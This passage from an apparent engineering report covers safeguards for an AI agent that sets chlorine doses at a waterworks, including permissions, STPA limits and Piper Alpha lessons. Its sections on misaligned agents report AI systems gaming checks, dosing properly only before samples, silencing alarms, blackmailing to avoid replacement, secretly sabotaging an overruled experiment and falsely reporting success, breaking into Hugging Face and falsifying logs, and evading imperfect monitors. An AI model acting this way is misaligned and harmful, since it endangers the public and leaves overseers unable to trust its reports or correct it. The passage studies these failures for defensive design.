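The plant also needs a rule for when the analysers disagree. A majority vote is a bad rule because it would have rejected the only true reading when the attacker lowered the readings of two of the three analysers. A safer rule is to return to the last setpoint that staff confirmed with a hand sample, stop the agent from changing it, and call an operator to take a new sample. An attacker could then disable the agent by causing disagreements, but staff can set the dose themselves until they find the cause.

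## Misaligned agents

A misaligned agent misbehaves without an attacker. Restoring the approved copy does not help, because that copy has the same fault. Nor does removing suspicious notes from the agent's input, because they did not cause the problem.

Most bad doses will have more ordinary causes. Suppose the agent at the example waterworks lowers the chlorine setpoint from 2.0 to 1.6 mg/L one night. The engineers have at least four explanations to consider:

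| Cause | What happened | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain error | The agent misread a laboratory result | It corrects the dose once someone points out the mistake |
| Model drift | The river has changed since engineers tuned the agent, so it now underestimates how much chlorine the water needs | Its estimates have been getting worse for weeks |
| Manipulation | A planted note or a false reading led it to the lower dose | The dose recovers without the note, or a hand sample contradicts the reading |
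| Misalignment | Managers asked it to save chlorine, and it did so in a way they would not accept | The dose recovers when engineers replay the night without the savings target |

The last test is inconclusive, because an agent that properly balances cost against safety would also change its dose when the cost target is removed. The engineers still have to ask whether the managers would have accepted 1.6 mg/L. Whether the agent is misaligned depends partly on what people wanted, and the engineers cannot determine that from the agent's log.

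### Meeting the letter of a goal

An agent may find a loophole that lets it meet a stated objective without doing what the user wanted. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) calls this specification gaming and gives the example of an AI assistant that reserved gym classes further ahead than the booking system allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. Researchers often use "reward hacking" for much the same thing. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

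The following plant examples are hypothetical. Suppose the law requires at least 0.2 mg/L of chlorine at the last tap in town, and the water loses 1.6 mg/L on the way there. At the normal dose of 2.0 mg/L, the water at the tap has 0.4 mg/L. Managers tell the agent to use as little chlorine as the law allows, so it lowers the dose to 1.8 mg/L, which saves about 880 kilograms a year and leaves exactly 0.2 mg/L at the tap. On a warm day the water loses 1.7 mg/L, and the level at the tap falls to 0.1 mg/L, below the legal minimum. The extra 0.2 mg/L was a safety margin that nobody had written into the instruction. Limiting the setpoint to between 1.5 and 2.5 mg/L would not have blocked the change.

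This is arguably the managers' fault, and they can fix it by asking for 0.4 at the tap. Gaming is harder to prevent when the target is sensible but the measurement is weak. If staff judge the agent by a hand sample every four hours and by the monthly chlorine bill, it could dose 2.0 before each sample and 1.6 in between, and every sample would pass. The agent would need no additional permissions to do this, though anyone who checked the historian would see the pattern.

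A misaligned agent could also tamper with alarms. The agent at the waterworks cannot change them, but suppose managers let it and asked it to reduce the number of alarms per shift. Engineers do this legitimately by removing duplicates. The agent could do it faster by silencing the high-chlorine alarm or raising its limit from 2.5 to 5.0 mg/L. There would be fewer alarms, but none would alert anyone to an overdose at 4.0 mg/L.

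Training can encourage such behaviour. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that earns a reward for completing a task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. In a simple version, where the agent can complete the task only by breaking the rule, breaking it pays on average when

g > p × c

where g is the reward, p is the chance of detection and c is the penalty. With a reward of 10 and a penalty of 50, breaking the rule pays whenever the monitor catches fewer than one violation in five. Developers can improve the monitor, but Baum argues that further training can also improve the agent's ability to evade it. An agent that can distinguish safety training from ordinary tasks may also learn to respect the rules only in safety training. This is an analysis of incentives, so it explains how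 misalignment can arise but gives no estimate of how often it does.

Deception makes gaming last longer. An agent deceives people when it leads them to believe something false, through a false statement or an omission. Staff would stop the waterworks agent the next morning if it reported that it was lowering the dose between samples, but the practice could continue for months if the agent truthfully reported only that every sample had passed.

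### The blackmail experiment of 2025

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment: How LLMs could be insider threats* (June 2025) reports an experiment with 16 models from several developers. According to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025), the experiment was a series of stress tests in simulated companies, where models under enough pressure chose harmful actions to achieve their goals or avoid being replaced.

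The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail or other insider-style misconduct in up to 96 percent of tests. It was most likely to do so when it faced replacement or a conflict between its goals. In one run, it read emails suggesting that the company would shut it down and threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. Models from other developers behaved similarly.

The main objection is that the situation was artificial. The researchers wrote the threat, the secret and the emails that connected them, and an agent at a waterworks is unlikely to find evidence of an affair alongside a notice of its own shutdown. Because the scenario was designed to provoke misconduct, the 96 percent rate is not a valid estimate of how often agents would misbehave in ordinary work.

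In their follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) agree that such results are not real-world incidents, and treat them as early warnings of specific failures that developers can measure and reduce before giving agents more authority. This is a good reason to run the experiment, but it does not make the rates more applicable to a plant.

The blackmail result is also out of date. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and says it has fully removed the behaviour from newer models. Lynch and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, are more cautious and describe "substantial progress".

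### What newer models do in simulations

In the follow-up, Lynch and colleagues looked for other failures. In one scenario, a model works as a research agent at a fictional AI laboratory, where the project lead has overruled its objection to an experiment. They ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models.

Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs and intervened openly in another 8. In one secret case, it reported that the run had completed successfully and admitted the change only when the project lead asked direct questions. Kimi K2.6 acted secretly once, and the other ten models never did. Open intervention without permission was much more common, and nine of the other models did it in 5 to 13 of their 20 runs.

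An agent that openly overrides engineers would also be a problem at a plant. Suppose the waterworks' engineers lower the dose to 1.8 mg/L for a trial, and the agent sets it back to 2.0 mg/L and tells everyone why. The agent may be right about the chemistry, but the engineers can no longer assume that their decisions will stay in effect. When the engineers and the agent both change the same setpoint, each may also undo the other's corrections.

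In a second scenario, the founder of a fictional company asks an agent to help hide a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered company records in all 20 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. Lynch and colleagues class the behavior as harmful compliance rather than misalignment because the user asked for it. The distinction is less clear in a plant, where the company deploys the agent but the user may be a technician who missed three chlorine samples and wants the records changed to hide this. An agent that complied would be helping a human insider.

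These numbers are rough. The researchers searched for scenarios that produced failures and tailored some of them to particular models, so they warn against using the rates to rank models. Finding no sabotage in 20 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 percent. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, although it sabotaged the experiment about as often in the other eight.

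### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious known case was a real attack. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit software flaws, and hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, examine the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack.

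Many of these agents had tasks they could not complete. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and the instructions ruled out any other method. The agents instead looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but they joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating.

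The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions because they mistakenly believed the scorer would read them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained false entries, all small and obvious tests. In a shorter summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. That is somewhat reassuring about their motives, but a falsified record would still mislead staff who relied on it.

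The incident went further than earlier ones. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled before this incident, includes 25 cases that combined overreach with deception. No agent in the report had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge important limits. They had six days on site and could not question the internal research model behind about 95 percent of the activity. Because there was so much material, they relied on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

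### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes several smaller cases involving four kinds of conduct: exploiting a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around a restriction to reach data, and getting around the limits of a browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

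Human error contributed to some of the more serious incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. An honest mistake about the setting may not fully explain the attacks. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm and still attacked. Anthropic calls the conduct misaligned but narrow, since the models kept to the exercise they had been given and never tried to hide what they did.

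The British government's AI Security Institute deliberately connected its test to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

The models in these security tests were assigned to attack a target, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. No waterworks would set up an agent that way. The October cases are closer to plant work because they include ordinary internal use, and the obstacles were routine ones such as a fee or a limit in a tool.

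### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

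| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, so the choice of model matters a great deal. But a low cheating rate does not guarantee honest reporting. According to OpenAI's announcement of the GPT-6.2 models, they failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did in two tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on "blocker deception". Asking an agent whether it cheated is also unreliable. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports the AI Security Institute's finding that all five models it tested on security tasks cheated and that most would not admit it when asked.

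Evidence from everyday use is plentiful but weak. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users described in public posts. An AI model sorted them, and nobody verified them. The model labelled 43 percent as overeagerness, 17 percent as destructive actions and 6 percent as reward hacking, and rated 3.4 percent as severe. We cannot calculate a failure rate from these figures because we don't know how many tasks agents completed without trouble. But they suggest that plants should worry at least as much about an agent that does more than staff asked as about one that games its targets.

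### From software tests to a plant

An embedded agent would probably run on one of these general models and inherit its habits. Habits can also spread from one kind of task to another. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic study in which an experimental model learned to cheat on coding tasks during training. It then began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do either. A learned controller like the one on the Japanese distillation column does not share these models and writes no reports in which it could lie, but it also pursues a score and could exploit a badly designed one.

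Plants also have the conditions in which agents cheat. Managers track chlorine use, energy and alarm counts, and any of these can become a target that leaves out something important. Obstacles are also common. For example, a partly blocked pump at the waterworks might deliver only enough chlorine for 1.7 mg/L when the agent has instructions to hold 2.0. Like many of the ExploitGym agents, it then has an impossible task, and raising the setpoint will not help. The agent can report the problem or omit it from its shift summary.

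The waterworks agent, however, has a much narrower job than the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which had general software tools, days to work and hundreds of collaborators. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents copy cheating from one another. The waterworks agent works alone and sends one number to one server. If it can truly send nothing else, most of the conduct in these incidents is impossible for it. This protection comes from the limited interface, so an agent that writes and runs its own code, as the assistant at Berkeley does, has many more ways around an obstacle even if its only task is to set the chlorine dose.

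Physical limits can prevent an agent from adding too much chlorine, but not too little. If the dosing pump can deliver at most 2.5 kilograms an hour, the dose cannot exceed 5.0 mg/L whatever the agent does. But the agent can still lower the dose, even to zero, and a target to save chlorine gives the agent a reason to do so. A physical limit also caps only the size of the harm, so the agent may cheat just as often with one in place.

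The evidence therefore gives reason to expect some specification gaming at plants, but not an attack on the scale of the Hugging Face incident from an agent that controls one setpoint. An agent is more likely to make a small change within the permitted range that improves a figure managers watch while worsening one they do not. Such a change would be harder to notice than a sudden jump to 4.0 mg/L and could last much longer.

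### What a plant-specific test would measure

None of these tests involved a waterworks, but Efroni's method could be adapted to one. It builds shortcuts into a task so that a program can reliably detect when an agent takes one, without a person or another AI model having to judge. The engineers could connect the agent, through its real interface, to a simulation of the plant. One shortcut might be a predictable sampling schedule, and another an alarm limit that the agent can change but has no reason to.

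The test should compare tasks that the agent can complete honestly with tasks that it cannot, such as holding 2.0 mg/L with the blocked pump. It should record what happened to the simulated water and whether the agent's report mentions what it did. The water's condition matters because ten minutes at 1.9 mg/L and a week at 1.0 mg/L would each count as one case of cheating, but only the second is likely to endanger anyone. Some runs should look as much like live operation as possible, in case the agent behaves better when it recognises a test.

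Engineers would then need to know how often the agent could take a shortcut in the real plant, which no general benchmark can measure. Suppose the agent makes 8,760 decisions a year and a shortcut is available in 1 percent of them, or about 88. At Gray Swan's lowest rate, 0.8 percent, the agent would cheat less than once a year on average. At the highest, 62.8 percent, it would cheat about 55 times. If shortcuts were ten times as common, both figures would be ten times as high. Applying Gray Swan's rates to the plant is also a guess, and results from the plant's own test would replace them.

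### Whether it matters if the agent intends harm

An agent's intent matters for safeguards it can learn about and avoid, but not for a fixed limit in the PLC. Suppose a check catches 90 percent of improper changes. A single mistake has a 10 percent chance of getting past it. An agent that tries another way after each refusal has an 88 percent chance of getting past it at least once in 20 independent attempts.

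Engineers can test for this kind of persistence without deciding whether software has intentions. In another of Lynch and colleagues' experiments, models had to label whether a second model had obeyed its operator. The second model had always refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said that this label would help train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong answer in 74.4 percent of cases. When the prompt said that the opposite label would have this effect, the model gave the wrong answer in 3.3 percent of cases, based on the same evidence.

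The waterworks could run a similar comparison by replaying the same night twice, once with a hand sample due and once without. If the agent doses properly only when a sample is due, staff should assume that it will adapt to other checks too, whether or not they consider this intentional.

The fix also depends on the cause. An agent that did not realise why the safety margin existed may need only a better instruction, but instructions are less dependable when a model understands the rule and breaks it anyway. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on security tasks and found that explicit warnings reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest warning, and a warning increased cheating in four models.

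The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training produced them. A plant's staff cannot do this alone because they have no access to the agent's training. They can restore the dose to 2.0 mg/L, revoke the agent's write access the same night, and send the records to the vendor.

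## Permissions for reading and changing the plant

An agent's permissions determine how much harm it can do before someone revokes its access. The usual rule for setting permissions is least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the access its task needs.

### Least privilege for an agent

The agent at the example waterworks needs its own account, so staff can lock it out without locking out an engineer. CISA and its partner agencies also advise operators to log an AI system under an identity separate from those of ordinary users and machines.

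Access should also be brief. New Business, a British business website, has published advice to give agents the minimum access for the shortest time they need it, with temporary credentials where possible. Suppose the waterworks agent receives a digital pass for each hourly dosing decision, and each pass expires after five minutes. Valid passes then exist for a total of only two hours a day, and a thief who copies one can use it for five minutes at most. But short expiry times do little against an attacker who has taken over the agent itself, because the agent will keep receiving new passes, so it is more important to limit what each pass permits.

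The operator can decide this for each action by asking how much damage it could do and whether staff could reverse it.

| Action | Possible harm | Can staff reverse it? | Agent's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read last week's chlorine readings | An outsider learns how the plant runs | No, but the harm is small | Always |
| Change the dose by 0.1 mg/L | A slightly wrong dose | The setting, but not the water already dosed | Automatic, within limits |
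| Raise the dose from 2.0 to 4.0 mg/L | Overdosed water reaches the town | The setting, but not the water already dosed | None |
| Change an alarm limit | Staff miss a later overdose | Yes, once someone notices | None |
| Rewrite the PLC's program | Limits and alarms stop working | Yes, from a backup, with manual dosing meanwhile | None |

Staff can reset a dose in seconds, but they cannot recover water that has already gone to the town, and the plant treats about 8 cubic metres a minute. The harm therefore depends on how soon someone notices the wrong dose. A changed alarm limit is also easy to reverse, but it is one of the most dangerous changes on the list because it delays the discovery of other problems.

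Read access needs limits too. The agent needs the shift notes to know which filters are running, but it doesn't need the safety system's test schedule, which could help an attacker time a chemical overdose. Staff could keep that schedule where the agent can't read it.

### The December 2025 guidance on AI in OT

The joint guidance that CISA published in December 2025 covers machine learning in general, including language models and agents. It has four principles:

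1. **Understand AI.** Staff should know how AI can fail, for example through model drift or invented answers, and should keep the skills to run the plant without it.
2. **Consider AI use in the OT domain.** Operators should check whether AI is the right tool, where their data will go, and when they can switch off AI features that a vendor has built into its equipment.
3. **Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks.** Operators should assign responsibilities, test the system away from live equipment first, and set performance thresholds below which the plant returns to conventional control.
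4. **Embed oversight and failsafe practices.** Operators should keep an inventory of AI components, log their inputs and outputs, and plan how to bypass or replace them.

The guidance recommends pushing data out of the control network to wherever the AI runs, so that the AI has no standing connection into the network. This suits an agent that only reads data, but an agent that sets doses has to send settings back, and the guidance does not describe a design for that.

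The waterworks could adapt the idea by moving the agent to a server outside the control network, where it would leave its proposed dose in a holding area. Once an hour, a small program inside the control network would collect the proposal, check that it is a single number within the limits, and pass it to the supervisory server. Every connection would start from inside the control network, so an attacker who took over the agent's server could submit a bad number but would have no open route to the PLC.

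The other is to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays in the AI's response. The agencies don't forbid such control, and they even discuss AI that updates control logic, for which they recommend safety thresholds or other points where a person has to step in. They are firmer about safety decisions, writing that language models "almost certainly should not" make them. An agent that enters chlorine doses without a person's approval is therefore an exception that its operator should be able to justify.

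The guidance is less helpful once an operator decides to make that exception. Its worked examples concern predictive maintenance, where the AI forecasts equipment failures and a person decides what to do. In one, the stated risk is that staff replace parts of a generator too early. The guidance gives no method for deciding how far an AI system may move a setpoint.

### Checking every request

Many control networks accept any command from inside, much as the one at Maroochy did. Under zero trust, the network instead checks each request, wherever it comes from. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other American government bodies, recommends checking identity, context and risk, and assuming that an attacker is already inside.

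Suppose the waterworks agent asks at 3 am to raise the dose from 2.0 to 2.2 mg/L. To check identity, the system confirms that the agent's credential is valid. To check context, it confirms that the analyser's reading is recent and that nobody is working on the dosing line. To check risk, it looks at the size of the change. If any check fails, the dose stays at 2.0 and an operator gets a call. The system doesn't have to judge whether the agent is trustworthy, which is useful because the agent's behaviour may change with an update.

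The guide also suggests setting read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC. The agent could then write the chlorine setpoint but not the alarm limit stored beside it. Many older devices cannot enforce such permissions, so CISA recommends protecting them with external measures such as network separation or a secure gateway. At the waterworks, a gateway in front of the PLC could reject every command from the agent except setpoint changes.

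The zero-trust guide covers people, devices and vendors' remote connections, and does not discuss AI agents. Like the December guidance, it is voluntary. CISA says so explicitly in the December document, while the guide only makes recommendations. An operator can still make parts of either document binding on a vendor by writing them into the contract.

### Deriving limits from harmful actions

Engineers can determine an agent's limits with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding how a control system can cause harm. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides it into four steps: define the losses and hazards to avoid, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out what could cause them. A control structure shows who commands what and what information comes back.

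Permissions depend mainly on the third step of STPA, which identifies unsafe control actions. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) lists four ways a control action can be unsafe: giving it, not giving it, giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and stopping it too soon or continuing it too long. The last applies only to actions with a duration, such as a chlorine setpoint, which stays in force until someone replaces it.

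An entry must also name the conditions that make the action harmful. "The agent sets the chlorine dose to 1.0 mg/L" is incomplete because that may be a good dose in winter. Suppose cold water loses 0.7 mg/L of chlorine on the way to the last tap in town. A dose of 1.0 mg/L then leaves 0.3 mg/L, which is above the legal minimum of 0.2 mg/L in the earlier example. If the water loses 1.7 mg/L on a warm day, the same dose leaves no chlorine at that tap.

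| How the action is harmful | Chlorine dose at the waterworks | Resulting limit |
|---|---|---|
| Given | The agent sets 1.0 mg/L on a warm day | The dose must exceed the expected loss by at least 0.3 mg/L |
| Withheld | The agent stays at 2.0 when a muddy river raises the loss to 2.0 | The agent must raise the dose or call an operator within ten minutes |
| Mistimed | The agent cuts the dose from 2.2 to 2.0 before a filter is back in service | The agent must not cut the dose until an operator confirms that the filter is running |
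| Held too long or stopped too soon | The agent keeps the dose at 3.0 for two days after a contamination scare ends | A dose above 2.5 expires after four hours unless an operator renews it |

Each limit restates a harmful action as a rule, which is how the handbook derives its constraints. Engineers should include an action even if a safeguard against it exists, since the safeguard may fail. The handbook describes the four categories as provably complete, but this covers only the types of action, so a team will still leave out of the table any condition it doesn't think of, such as a muddy river.

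The fourth step connects the table to the three ways an agent can depart from its authorisation. The *STPA Handbook* lists causes that include a flawed decision rule, which an attacker may have introduced, and a false picture of the process. A compromised agent may have a flawed rule, a manipulated agent may have a false picture, and a misaligned agent may follow a rule that leaves out something people wanted. All three could set the dose to 1.0 mg/L on a warm day, and the same limit would stop them. The handbook analyses human operators in the same way as software, so the table would need few changes if a person set the dose.

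STPA is a worst-case method and does not estimate how likely each harmful action is, so an operator who can afford only two of the four limits would need another way to decide which two to use.

### Range and rate limits at the waterworks

The simplest limits to program are a fixed range and a maximum rate of change. For example, the PLC might accept only values between 1.0 and 3.0 mg/L from the agent, and move the actual setpoint towards the requested value by at most 0.2 mg/L an hour. This range covers the low setpoints used in winter and the high ones used during a contamination scare.

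If the agent wrongly requests 3.0 mg/L, the dose takes five hours to rise from 2.0 to that level. Staff take a hand sample every four hours, so they take at least one while the dose is rising.

| Hours after the request | Dose with the rate limit | Extra chlorine with the limit | Extra chlorine without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 mg/L | 0.05 kg | 0.50 kg |
| 2.5 | 2.5 mg/L | 0.31 kg | 1.25 kg |
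| 4 | 2.8 mg/L | 0.80 kg | 2.00 kg |
| 5 | 3.0 mg/L | 1.25 kg | 2.50 kg |

If staff discover the error at the four-hour sample, the limit will have prevented 60 percent of the extra chlorine. The sample will match the analyser, because both are correct, so it will lead staff to the error only if the person taking it asks why the dose is 2.8.

However, the rate limit delays the high-chlorine alarm, which is set at 2.5 mg/L. If the agent requests a dose of 3.0 mg/L, the alarm takes two and a half hours to sound, whereas without the limit it would sound within minutes. The PLC should therefore alert an operator as soon as the agent requests a large change.

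### What these limits miss

An agent can gradually move the dose to a harmful level without breaking either limit. Suppose it lowers the setpoint by 0.01 mg/L a day, a twentieth of the change it is allowed to make in an hour. After 30 days the dose is 1.7 mg/L, still well within the range. But on a normal day the water loses 1.6 mg/L on its way to the last tap, so it arrives with only 0.1 mg/L.

The plant could also limit how far the dose may move from the most recent value that an operator confirmed with a sample from the last tap. With a limit of 0.2 mg/L, the drift would stop at 1.8 mg/L on day 20, when the tap still meets the legal minimum on a normal day. The first rule in the STPA table would stop it sooner, at 1.9 mg/L, if the agent does not supply the estimate of expected loss. Otherwise, an agent that underestimates the loss would also lower its own limit.

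Permitted changes can also be harmful in combination. Disinfection depends on both the amount of chlorine and how long it stays in contact with the water. Suppose the waterworks holds water in a tank for 30 minutes after dosing, and engineers require the dose multiplied by the minutes to be at least 25. Managers now let the agent lower the tank's level as well, which can cut the contact time to 15 minutes. Ignoring the chlorine that the water uses up in the tank, the results are:

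| Dose | Contact time | Dose × minutes | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 mg/L | 30 minutes | 60 | Yes |
| 1.0 mg/L | 30 minutes | 30 | Yes |
| 2.0 mg/L | 15 minutes | 30 | Yes |
| 1.0 mg/L | 15 minutes | 15 | No |

Separate limits on the dose and the level would allow the combination in the last row, but a limit on their product would block it. Finding such combinations gets harder as the agent gains permissions, since 20 settings form 190 pairs. This is a good reason to add permissions one at a time and repeat the analysis for each.

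### Piper Alpha and the state of the plant

A permitted change can also be dangerous because of work that someone else is doing. The best-known example is the destruction of Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, on 6 July 1988. At about 9.45 pm, one of two pumps that handled condensate, a flammable liquid, stopped and would not restart. The operators knew that the maintenance due on the other pump had not begun, so they apparently started that pump.

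They did not know that workers had removed the pump's pressure relief valve under a separate permit and covered the opening with a plate that was not fully tightened. Condensate leaked out and exploded at about 10 pm. As little as 30 kilograms may have caused the first explosion. The explosions and fires killed 167 people. Macleod and Richardson (2018) explain in *Piper Alpha* that most of the physical evidence sank, so this is the sequence the public inquiry considered most likely.

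The information existed but did not reach the operators. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005) reports that the permits for the pump and the valve did not refer to each other, and that nobody mentioned the valve at the shift handover or in the logs. The safety office filed suspended permits by trade rather than location, so even an operator who looked might have missed the second permit. The valve's position was also out of sight, one floor above the pump.

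The operators' permission to start the pump needed to lapse while part of it was missing. Stricter rules about who could start it would not have helped, because starting it was part of their job. The waterworks can build this kind of lapse into the agent's access. While anyone has unfinished work on the dosing pump, its pipes or the analyser, the agent should be unable to change the dose, even if the work has stopped for the night.

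An agent could search every permit in seconds, and might have found the second permit on Piper Alpha. But it would depend on complete records, and staff there often left out signatures and test results. Software should therefore not replace physical isolation. Macleod and Richardson note that nobody had locked the pump's isolation valves shut. Locks might have stopped the operators whatever the paperwork showed.

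### Permits to work

The permits on Piper Alpha were part of a permit-to-work system, which plants use for hazardous jobs such as welding or opening a pipe. *Why are permit to work systems important?*, from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, describes a permit as a formal statement of what work will be done, when, and which parts of the plant are safe. The people doing the work sign it to show that they understand the risks. HSE adds that a permit does not by itself make a job safe. It recommends linking related permits and displaying them so that staff can check which equipment is isolated.

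A permit, like a short-lived credential, expires. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics* (2021) gives the example of a high-risk permit that lasts up to 12 hours or until the end of the shift, after which work must stop until someone reissues it. But a permit also requires the holder to hand the equipment back in a safe condition, and HSE's *Permit to Work Systems* lists failure to do so among the possible causes of a major accident. When an agent's credential expires, its last setpoint stays in place, so the waterworks could add a hand-back rule that returns the dose to the last confirmed value whenever the agent's access ends unexpectedly.

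Routine hourly doses can rely on the programmed limits and should not each require a permit. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that unnecessary permits devalue the system. Unusual work, such as letting the agent test a new dosing strategy for a day, justifies a permit that lists a named person, an end time and the other jobs under way.

### Changes to control logic and models

Permits cover temporary work. For lasting changes, plants use management of change, a formal review before anyone alters the equipment, the software or a procedure. Piper Alpha needed such a review long before the accident, when the operating company added gas processing beside the control room. Its designers had planned for oil fires. According to Macleod and Richardson, nobody properly revised the worst case to include an explosion, and the first blasts badly damaged the control room and put the radio room out of action.

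CISA's zero-trust guide recommends that a board review changes, considering engineering, safety, operations, maintenance and physical limits such as power. A manager then authorises the change, and staff make a full backup immediately before and after it. This is established practice for control logic. If an agent proposes a new PLC program, the proposal should go through the same review as an engineer's, however sound the agent's explanation looks. Above all, reviewers should check whether the new program still contains the range and rate limits.

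A model update also needs a review, even if no plant setting changes, because the limits engineers derived for the old version may not be enough for the new one. A new standing instruction, tool or source of documents needs a review for the same reason. At the waterworks, engineers could replay last year's readings and notes through both versions, examine every hour in which the doses differ by more than 0.1 mg/L, and go through the STPA table again. They should also keep the old version ready to restore.

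Reviewing each version of the model is hard if the vendor updates it without notice. If each review takes two working days and the vendor releases a version every week, the reviews take 104 working days a year. The operator needs a contract that lets it stay on one version and choose when to change. A security flaw may still make an update urgent, and CISA advises plants to decide in advance how to speed up the review in such cases.

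### What tight limits cost

A restriction can also remove protection. Staff on Piper Alpha switched the fire pumps from automatic to manual whenever divers were in the water, so that the pumps could not start and suck a diver into an intake. Because diving was routine, the pumps were on manual most of the time. After the explosion, smoke and fire kept anyone from reaching the pumps to start them.

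A 1983 audit had recommended ending the practice, and other platforms used manual mode only while divers were near the intakes. The restriction removed whatever chance the pumps had of saving Piper Alpha, though they might not have saved it anyway. Tests two months earlier had found about half of the sprinkler heads in one critical area blocked, according to the Center for Chemical Process Safety.

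The rate limit at the waterworks could have a similar effect. Suppose heavy rain raises the chlorine loss from 1.6 to 2.2 mg/L, so the dose has to rise from 2.0 to 2.6 mg/L. At the limit of 0.2 mg/L an hour, the increase would take three hours, which could make the agent slower than the people it was meant to help.

Limits that vary with the direction of the change and the conditions at the time would have fewer drawbacks. The PLC could let the dose rise faster when a separate instrument confirms that the river is muddy, and let it return immediately to the last confirmed dose at any time. Staff should also be able to bypass the agent's limits from their own accounts. CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and recommends special short-lived accounts for it, with strict records. It also warns that staff may set up unapproved workarounds if temporary access isn't granted promptly.

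Before giving the agent write access, the operator can measure how often the limits would block or slow good doses. Suppose the agent only recommends doses for six months, and the limits would have blocked or slowed 50 of its roughly 4,380 recommendations. If operators judge 45 of the 50 to have been right, the limits are probably too tight. The other five still matter, because one dangerous dose could outweigh many small improvements. Before loosening the limits for every situation, engineers should look for a condition that separates the two groups, such as how muddy the river is.

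The trial may also show that the agent is useful only for a few predictable adjustments, such as adding 0.2 mg/L when a filter is out of service. An ordinary program could make those adjustments without reading text that an attacker might have written. CISA's December guidance advises operators to consider established tools before more complex AI, and in this case the waterworks should probably choose the ordinary program.

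## Separation of duties between agents and people

Restricting an agent's permissions limits the harm it can do alone, but some permitted changes could still do too much harm. For these, plants use separation of duties, which divides an action so that no single party can complete it. In an accounts department, for example, the clerk who enters a payment cannot also approve it. At the example waterworks, the agent could propose a chlorine dose that takes effect only if a second party agrees. A good second party is hard to find, since another agent may repeat the first one's mistakes and a person may approve without checking the proposal.

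### The two-person rule

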